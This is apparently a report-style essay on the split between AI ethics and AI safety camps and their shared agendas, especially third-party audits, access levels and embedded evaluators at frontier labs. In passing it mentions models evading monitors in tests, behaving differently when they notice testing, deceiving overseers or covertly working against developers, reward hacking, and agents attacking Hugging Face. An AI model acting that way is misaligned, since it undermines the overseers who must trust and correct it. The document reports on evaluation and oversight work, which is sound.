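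Lazar and Nelson conclude that "only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI", a line quoted in Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026). The word "potential" shows that they were not asking anyone to ignore future risks. The word "only" is harder to defend, because removing information about dangerous pathogens from a model's training data might reduce a risk whoever owns the model. They could reply that this still depends on institutions, since a company has to choose to remove the information and keep doing so under commercial pressure. The editorial makes a strong case that technical work is insufficient, but a weaker one that it achieves little by itself.

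Some people in AI safety objected to the wider definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects that need different names. He guessed that people who work on bias were broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked only that people name the particular risk they mean. Albergotti worried that work on bioweapons risks would lose support if politicians associated it with arguments about diversity.

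Nelson replied that the broad meaning came first. She said academic researchers and company safety teams had used it, and the British government had narrowed it when it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. She pointed out that Vice-President Kamala Harris had used the broad meaning at about the same time, in a speech that mentioned consumer fraud and the surveillance of workers. But Albergotti reports that for most of the previous decade, "AI safety" was an informal term used by a small group concerned with catastrophe. Both histories may be accurate, since engineers have long worked on software safety while a separate group used the same word more narrowly.

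Chen (2023) objected from the other direction in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, uneasy that Harris's speech tied policy to "safe AI" even though the speech covered present harms. Chen is policy director at Data & Society, a research institute that supports the sociotechnical approach. Winning the argument over a word has limited value. The British institute that Nelson criticised had itself called for "sociotechnical infrastructure" in January 2024, but its use of the word does not show what it went on to test.

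Lazar also co-organised a workshop on 16 and 17 November 2023 where safety researchers met in person with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. It ended on the day Altman was dismissed. Stanford HAI (2024), the university institute that co-hosted the workshop, published a report on it. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* drew on the editorial in proposing ways to extend safety research, and found that the groups' hopes for AI overlapped considerably despite past conflict.

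### The International AI Safety Report

Any change the four researchers' participation made to what counts as AI safety would most likely show in the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support the report. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat. The writers have full control over the content and do not recommend policies.

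The 2025 edition had 96 contributors, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Raji and Kapoor were among the 28 members of the writing group. Narayanan and Nelson were senior advisers, as were Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn about loss of control. For the 2026 edition, Narayanan and Nelson stayed on as advisers and Kapoor as a writer. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of the gap between ethics and safety papers, joined the writing group. Raji was one of 15 members of the first writing group who did not return, so her absence is not a sign that one camp was pushed out.

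Critics who say that AI safety neglects fairness can check that claim against the two tables of contents. Each figure below is the number of pages from the start of one section to the start of the next.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 8 | no section |
| Privacy | 5 | no section |
| Environment | 11 | no section |
| Copyright | 5 | no section |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
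| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| All risk sections, including others | 87 | 51 |

Judged by page count, the charge was wrong in 2025. The first five subjects, all familiar in AI ethics, filled 38 pages, compared with 26 for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Bengio and his coauthors also treated bias as an established harm, with new evidence of subtler forms, while reporting that experts disagreed about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

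Both editions cover only general-purpose AI, and this limit matters more than how many pages they give to bias. Most of the systems in Raji's 2022 paper that falsely accused benefit claimants or misidentified suspects were built for a single task, so they fall outside the report.

Roel Dobbe, who had earlier co-written work with Raji, made a different criticism a week after the 2025 edition came out. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) acknowledged that the report listed bias, privacy and the environment among the risks, but objected that it did not discuss how complete the list was or how the risks had been chosen. Dobbe also thought the report relied too much on technical remedies. In his view, safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers, and a reliable model can still be part of an unsafe system. He welcomed the report's mention of system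 safety, the branch of engineering that takes this approach. The following year, he was among the informal reviewers.

The charge of neglect is much stronger against the 2026 edition, which dropped the sections on bias, privacy, the environment and copyright. The share of the risk pages covering cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control rose from 30% to 43%, although the number of those pages fell slightly. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope, after consultation, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that a careful review is most useful where the science is most uncertain, and that other assessments cover the broader concerns.

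Uncertainty does not fully explain which subjects stayed. The 2026 edition still covers scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, which it describes as well documented, and the previous year's new findings on subtle bias suggest that bias was not settled. The choice of subjects more closely follows the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments associated the frontier of AI with misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity, and listed fairness, accountability and privacy among AI's broader effects.

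The second part of the justification has more support. Bengio and colleagues named a United Nations panel as one body that would cover the broader concerns. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), which followed in July, has a section on human rights, information and democracy, so governments can find both subjects by reading both reports. But only one of the two has "safety" in its title, and it leaves out much of what Lazar and Nelson had argued safety should include, though Nelson is still one of its senior advisers.

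## Proposals for a policy agenda both camps could support

Other researchers had looked for policies that both camps could support before Toner did. They made four attempts to bring the camps together between 2018 and 2021, before the pause letter made the quarrel famous. These researchers wrote about "near-term" and "long-term" AI, which roughly match the priorities of AI ethics and AI safety.

### From reconciliation to policy

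Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, called the two groups "presentists" and "futurists". In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Baum argued that the more important division was between people who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting and people who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who care about society could work together to change the habits of AI researchers, do technical research that is useful for any AI system, and build expertise in government. Officials who learn about AI from today's cases would be better prepared for later ones.

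Baum also wanted some policies to be general enough to still apply as technology changes, and repeated another scholar's example, "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". Both camps could accept that only because it doesn't define "beneficial", and they would disagree as soon as someone had to apply it. Baum noticed that the belief that all lives matter equally leads some people to fight racial bias and others to neglect it in favor of the far larger number of people who may live in the future.

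In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) call the divide a mistake and give each side a reason to read the other's work. They write in the abstract that policies and collaborations developed now could affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on immediate problems could use long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency plans.

Some of the conflict came from the labels "near-term" and "long-term." Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people used them for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Someone who studies how today's apps could change expectations of privacy over several decades is working on current technology and long-term effects. The labels also led people to misread each other. The AI researcher Oren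 Etzioni disputed Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. Clearer terms can prevent that kind of mistake, but they cannot resolve disagreements about how likely a catastrophe is or how much money to spend on preventing one.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) therefore looked for a way for the two camps to cooperate without settling such questions. They expected the camps to have more influence if they acted together, and cited three historical cases in support. They suggested that a public feud had damaged nanotechnology research in the early 2000s, whereas biologists had agreed on safety standards for genetic engineering in 1975, and scientists opposed to missile defences had helped bring about the 1972 arms control treaty. Three selected cases cannot show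 that unity caused the successes. The opponents of missile defence had also agreed on a specific goal, which the two AI camps still had to find.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

Stix and Maas borrowed their solution, the "incompletely theorised agreement", from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes people who agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it, but not on fundamental principles. When they disagree about something abstract, they turn to something more specific.

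In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), Sunstein observes that people can support laws to protect endangered species for different reasons. One supporter may believe in a duty to nature, another may want stable ecosystems, and a third may hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. The United States Sentencing Commission is a harder case. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, and had no evidence of how small changes in punishment affected crime. They based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had given in the past. This allowed them to agree on a set of rules, but Sunstein warns that those past sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice, so rules that people agree on can still be bad.

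Both camps could support incident reporting for AI. Developers would have to report serious failures to a public body, which could investigate them and publish its findings.

A supporter from AI ethics might start with people whom AI systems are already harming. A woman whose benefits stop because of a faulty fraud detector usually cannot find out whether it has made the same mistake about anyone else. The company may know, but it has good reasons to keep quiet. Courts and regulators cannot hold the company responsible for a pattern of errors they cannot see, so it should have to report the errors.

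A supporter from the AI safety camp might argue that companies should have to report failures even when they cause no harm, such as a model evading its monitors during a test. Future systems will probably share some features with present ones, so these failures could be useful warnings that help people learn how to prevent a catastrophe before one happens. Other developers and the government will miss those warnings if companies keep them secret.

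Both arguments assume that companies know about failures that outsiders cannot see. Beyond that, the two supporters need not agree about superintelligence, future generations or which harm is worse.

Stix and Maas thought this approach could work for publishing research that might be misused, military AI, disinformation, and systems that watch or manipulate people. Limits on surveillance, for instance, would protect privacy now and make it harder for a future regime to impose its values permanently. They recommended the approach for urgent problems where the deeper dispute is unlikely to end soon. They warned against agreeing on a vague principle, such as responsible development, because it can discourage open argument without changing what any company does.

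### Arnold and Toner's agenda

In August 2024, Zachary Arnold, a lawyer at Georgetown's CSET, and Helen Toner published a more concrete list in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*. They called the two camps "doomers" and "ethicists" and proposed policies that each could support for its own reasons. They drew the policies from their research and conversations with advocates, and did not claim that the list was complete.

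They wanted more **public-sector expertise**, which would require higher salaries, faster hiring and better-funded agencies. AI ethics would gain regulators who could recognise when a lending system breaks discrimination law. AI safety would gain officials who could question a company's claim that a new model is safe to release.

Those officials would need better **measurement science**, meaning reliable ways to test AI. Developers relied heavily on red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Red-teaming can expose a fault, but other testers can rarely reproduce the result or compare it with other systems, and companies can publicise only the results that make them look good. Better tests would let ethics researchers compare how often rival products make mistakes about different groups, and let safety researchers find out whether a model has acquired a dangerous ability.

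In **third-party audits**, organisations independent of the developer would do the testing. Arnold and Toner suggested that federal agencies require an auditor's certificate for at least some of the AI they buy. They also suggested a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the firms auditing public companies' accounts. The AI ethics camp would get outside evidence about how a system treats people, and the AI safety camp would get an outside check on what the system can do and on the developer's precautions.

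They proposed a public system for **incident tracking and disclosure**, with government funding and powers to investigate, as in aviation. This would go beyond the volunteer databases that collect published reports. Developers of high-stakes systems would also disclose information about their training data, internal tests and risk management. Information about training data can help ethics researchers find the source of a bias, and test results can alert safety researchers to a new danger before anyone is hurt.

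Finally, they wanted clear **liability**, so that developers of unreasonably risky or harmful AI would pay for the damage. This appeals to the ethics camp because it offers compensation to people AI has already harmed, and to the safety camp because it gives companies a reason to be careful. The safety camp gains less from liability than from the other proposals, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and there might be no defendant left after the worst disasters.

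### What the United States has adopted

By late 2026 the federal government had adopted little of this agenda, although several states had passed laws on audits, incident reports or disclosure.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, was still short of expertise, had no permanent head and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre had stopped publishing its research, which set back measurement science somewhat, but a House committee had approved a bill to authorise the centre's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

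Third-party audits were still only a proposal. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require frontier developers to undergo them, as Baeza Garcia reported in July in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Incident reports and disclosure depended on the same bill. In September, President Trump asked companies to join a voluntary safety pact but did not explain how his administration would monitor it. Liability had made the least visible progress, since none of the bill's requirements listed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) concerns who pays for harm.

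Congress was slow with AI bills in general. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The lack of progress therefore does not show that the two camps failed to agree.

### Where agreement can fail

Supporters of incident reporting could disagree about what counts as a "serious" incident. If it means one that injures someone or denies them a service, the faulty fraud detector counts and the model that evaded its monitors does not. If it means a sign of catastrophic risk, the reverse is true. A law could cover both, but it would apply to many more companies and cost more to enforce. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the safety camp's definition. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said it would focus on the largest developers and most advanced models and protect Americans from catastrophic risk. An ethics researcher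 who campaigned for incident reporting might therefore get a law that doesn't cover the incidents she had in mind.

Limited funding causes a similar problem. Both camps want better tests, but a test for racial bias in hiring does little to show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A testing centre with $10 million a year has to choose which tests to develop first. Arnold and Toner's agenda gives it no way to choose, because they did not try to change either camp's priorities.

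A bill can also give one camp what it wants at the other's expense. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act later came. The draft combined twice-yearly audits of four leading AI companies with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Unions and consumer advocates objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Someone mainly worried about frontier models could have thought the exchange worthwhile, but it would have set back anyone relying on state law to protect workers or consumers.

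Critics of the draft did not divide so neatly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. People from both camps could support or oppose the same bill for different reasons.

A broader objection is that coalitions hide disagreements that people ought to have in public. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that groups can appear united to regulators without examining their differences. Problems that involve both fields may then get no attention, and one side can mention the other's concerns as cover for keeping its own priorities unchanged. Allies may also hold back criticism to avoid conflict. Stix and Maas acknowledged a related danger, that two groups might settle on one policy too early when longer debate would have led both to prefer another.

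The camps could work more closely together while pursuing this agenda. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging on specific problems, but doubt that the two communities should merge. Roytburg and Miller go further and propose shared research programmes and venues. In a joint statement on incident reporting, the two camps could acknowledge their dispute by listing the incidents each wants to include.

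### The argument from a common opponent

Arnold and Toner responded to such worries by arguing that technology companies and investors were preparing to fight regulation of any kind, and that the two camps were helping them by attacking each other. One well-known venture capitalist's manifesto had listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies. Dozens of AI bills had stalled in Congress.

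Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, by a self-described member of the safety community, reports that Meta had thirty lobbyists working on AI in the United States, and that IBM had about ten working on it full-time. Two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with companies or trade associations. The writer also suspected Meta's Nick Clegg of encouraging the quarrel when he urged people to concentrate on current problems instead of speculative ones. His remark is weak evidence of a strategy, since plenty of people with no connection to Meta agreed with him.

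The figures show that the companies had far more lobbyists, but not that the quarrel made them more successful. Both camps supported the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, as the same article points out, even though they were still quarrelling. Congress passes few bills of any kind, so it might have ignored a united coalition too.

The industry has also become harder to treat as a single opponent. OpenAI, which Transformer accused of lobbying to weaken the EU's law, has since asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. In November 2026 Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, asked the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). A company that accepts some regulation can bargain over which rules it gets. It might agree to audits of frontier models in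 return for a freeze on state laws, and safety campaigners would then have to choose between the offer and their allies.

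## Third-party audits, from face recognition to frontier models

Third-party audits have a longer history in both camps than most of the proposals on Arnold and Toner's list. Ethics researchers began by testing products already on sale, which anyone can do. Safety researchers began with unreleased models, which auditors can test only if the company gives them access. Much of the recent debate is about how auditors can get that access without becoming dependent on the company.

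### Gender Shades and what followed

The best-known audit in AI ethics is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used them to test products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classify a person's gender from their face. IBM's product misclassified 12.1% of the faces overall, but its error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men.

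Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) to see whether publicity from the first audit had changed anything. They added Amazon and Kairos to the companies tested.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

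All three companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named improved, and even IBM now did better than the two companies they had not named. Public criticism probably helped, but five companies are a small sample, and a company can improve on a test it knows about without improving as much elsewhere.

Outsiders can usually test a product only once people are using it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji and eight co-authors, most of them at Google, proposed that companies also audit their own systems before release. A company's auditors would set the scope, work out who might be affected, collect documents about the data and design, test the system, and decide whether the risk was acceptable. They can see far more than outsiders, but they work for the company. Two of the co-authors, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's AI ethics team. By February 2021 both had left in a dispute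 that began over *Stochastic Parrots*.

Raji returned to outside auditors in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), written with three colleagues including the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho. They compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health care, and found that the rules varied widely on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and who acts on the findings. They concluded that audits were unlikely to hold AI companies accountable unless those rules were carefully designed.

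### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The safety camp came to audits because AI companies were making promises that outsiders couldn't check. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and nearly 60 co-authors urged companies to make claims specific enough for outsiders to verify. For example, "We test our models carefully" is too vague, but another team could check the claim that "An outside team spent three weeks trying to make this model write working malware, and failed." They proposed third-party audits, shared records of incidents, and rewards for people who report either safety faults or biases, which were a concern of the ethics camp.

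The practice that developed was narrower. OpenAI writes in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams tested how well the model could work on long tasks by itself, whether it would deceive the people overseeing it, whether it could plan laboratory experiments, and how well it could attack computer systems. These are tests of dangerous capabilities, meaning things a model can do that could contribute to severe harm.

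Most such tests took place shortly before release, on the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late and too narrow. A company's staff may use a model internally long before the public can. The danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that final tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

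The argument about procedures is close to the one Raji and Dobbe drew from the Uber crash, though the two camps reached it separately, from different accidents.

Brundage now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that works on standards for auditing frontier AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he co-authored, proposes that auditors examine a company's practices as well as its models. It describes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that would still work if the company were trying to deceive its auditors.

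### How an audit works

Auditors have to settle the scope first, whether they are examining software that ranks job applicants or testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor of hiring software needs to know which jobs the software is for, which groups to compare and how large a difference is too large. An auditor testing for weapons risk has to decide what kind of attacker to imagine, because advice that is useless to a trained biologist may be valuable to a beginner.

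The weapons auditor also has to decide which other software the attacker would use. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, warned in October that the software around a model could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The hiring auditor similarly has to consider whether recruiters would follow the software's ranking or ignore it.

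Next, each auditor needs access. The hiring auditor can learn a lot from outside by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. To find out what happened to real applicants, the auditor needs the employers' records, including data on race and sex, which some employers do not keep. The weapons auditor usually needs a version of the model without its safety training, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered correctly. Only the developer can supply that version, unless the model is free to download.

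The tests require different statistics. If the software passes 60 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women, the pass rates are 30% and 18%, and the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The hiring auditor measures something that happens every day, so a few hundred ordinary cases can be enough.

An auditor who tests whether a model will help with weapons is looking for rare failures. If testers ask for dangerous help 300 times and never get it, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who tried a thousand times at that rate would succeed about ten times. The calculation also assumes that the testers were as skilful as the attacker, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

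Both auditors should declare conflicts of interest, such as shares in the company or hopes of further work from it. Such conflicts are harder to avoid in frontier AI, because few people have the expertise and many of them have friends or former colleagues at the companies. People also disagree about who should pay the evaluators.

A hiring auditor can publish the full method and results so that other researchers can repeat the test, but publishing a model's most dangerous answers about weapons would help attackers. Readers of a weapons audit therefore have to trust a summary, which makes the auditor's independence more important.

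Finally, someone has to act on an audit's findings. In June 2020, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended sales of its product to police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law governing it. The companies made these announcements during protests over the killing of George Floyd, so the audits were only part of the reason. If an audit finds that a frontier model is dangerous, the company might add safeguards or delay the release, but it might also decide that a competitor would release something similar anyway.

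### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels for describing an outside tester's access.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer discloses | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
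| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal values and train the model further on chosen data | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all the model's internal activity and control how further training works | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

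A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Suppose the probability of a dangerous one-word answer is 1 in 10,000. A black-box tester would have to ask 10,000 times, on average, to see it once, but a grey-box tester who can read the probabilities would find it after asking once. Grey-box testers can also train a model on harmful examples to find out what it could do if an attacker removed its safeguards.

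Deeper access can reveal details that a company may want to keep secret. Testers can use the same probabilities to work out a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers accounts that expire, and recording what the testers open.

Testers also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most tests, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got about a week. With less than three weeks, testers can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that failed. But a longer period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

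These access levels suit the weapons auditor much better than the hiring auditor. Buolamwini and Gebru measured error rates using only products on sale. The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues list concern the developer's training data, settings, tests and safeguards. A bias auditor would also want records of what happened to the people the system judged, which the developer may not have because its customers keep them. For example, an auditor could not learn from white-box access to a model that a recruiter had ignored the women it ranked highest.

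### Shared rules for outside testers

Many testers have no agreement with a company. In March 2024, hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter, *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation*, asking companies to protect good-faith research. Under the companies' terms of service, people who tested safeguards could face suspension or legal action. Testing for racist output carries the same risk as testing for weapons advice, so people in both AI ethics and AI safety had a reason to sign.

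A 2025 proposal dealt with what happens after a tester finds a flaw. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a paper by 34 authors with ties to 24 organisations, including Princeton, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Mozilla, Google and Humane Intelligence, which runs public tests of AI systems. According to the paper, testers often did not know what to report or to whom, and some told one company about a flaw that also affected several others.

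They designed a standard report form that records the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. If a flaw concerns a model's answers, the tester should also report how often it occurs. A coordination centre would pass each report to the affected developers, app makers and government agencies, and later to the public. It would delay publishing sensitive flaws so that companies could fix them first. They also wanted companies to offer rewards for finding other kinds of flaws besides security flaws.

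Longpre and Appel distinguish three degrees of independence. A company's own staff do first-party evaluations, contractors do second-party ones, and people with no contract with the company do third-party ones. *Gender Shades* was a third-party audit by this strict definition. An evaluator who signs an agreement to work inside a company is closer to a second party, even if unpaid. People usually use "third party" more loosely, for any organisation that does not belong to the developer, which obscures this difference.

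People who do have an agreement need to know whether its terms are good enough. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, published *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1) on 4 December 2025 to set a minimum for those terms. Transluce, the non-profit research lab that founded and chairs the forum, lists AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist.

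The AEF-1 standard covers an evaluator's independence, access and openness. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for enough access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", and point out that it does not specify when a tester needs which kind of access. An evaluator and a company could therefore both claim to meet the standard while disagreeing about whether the test was deep enough. Its advantage is that evaluators can use one checklist to tell readers what conditions they worked under.

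### The letter on embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, with access to systems and staff similar to an employee's. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, for this role and immediately committed Anthropic to the plan.

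Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also publicly supported outside evaluators. Anthropic and other companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

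The pledges left most of the terms open. On 18 September more than 100 people, and later more than 200, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which cites posts by all five company leaders. The signatories welcomed the pledges and set five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. The company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. They should disclose conflicts of interest and reduce them.
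2. Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them tell others where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should have direct contact with the company's board. The company may redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
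4. The company should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding should be secure even if the company dislikes the results.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's senior staff who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with employees. Exceptions should protect data about customers and other outsiders.

The signatories also asked companies to keep expanding access for other researchers, so that embedded evaluators would not become a substitute for public scrutiny.

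The people who signed the letter disagree about what AI will become, but they asked companies for the same terms. They include Joy Buolamwini, whose audit had needed no company's permission, Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI will replace humans as the leading intelligence, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI is a normal technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, also signed. So did Seth Lazar, Daniel Ho, Miles Brundage and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden's White House on AI.

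They could do so partly because the letter doesn't specify which risks matter most. The signatories wanted evaluators to study AI systems, company practices and "any significant incidents of real-world harm", across "a range of priority risk areas". Each could read their own concerns into those phrases. Sunstein described this kind of agreement, and it left the signatories with no common position on what evaluators should look at first.

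Some signatories also had a professional interest in the outcome. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed, as did staff from METR and from SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Their organisations could expect to become embedded evaluators, and the ban on other significant business with the company would exclude some of their commercial competitors. The same ban is standard in financial auditing, so this interest is no reason to reject the conditions, but it makes these signatories' support weaker evidence for them than Buolamwini's or Hinton's.

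The signatories gave AEF-1 as an example of how to write down such conditions and linked to early uses of it, including a mental health evaluation by Transluce and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For that report, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. Evaluators have thus applied the same standard to harm that chatbots might do to their users now and to the risks of models that the public has not seen.

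### What the first agreements granted

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced a partnership in which the consulting company Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may struggle to meet the letter's first condition if much of that AI is Anthropic's.

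METR's arrangement is closer to what the signatories wanted. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees desks, equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can redact certain categories of sensitive information, and Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

METR staff had been at Anthropic since 12 August, a month before the pledges. Over eleven weeks, they did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on testing, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified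 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative for their conclusions about risk. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Anyone who fears a race between developers would share that concern, but a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons.

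Anthropic removed nothing from a less searching review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the older terms of that review let it veto publication. The review drew only on the company's internal report. Deeper access gave METR better evidence, but Anthropic would not let it publish much of that evidence.

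METR has published a disagreement with a company whose work it reviewed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI was more cautious. In September it had published principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms of three of the agreements show how widely "embedded" assessments can vary.

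| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people; first assessment took eleven weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact set categories of information | OpenAI can request redactions; staff conversations need confirmation | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
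| Subject | How much AI speeds up AI research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

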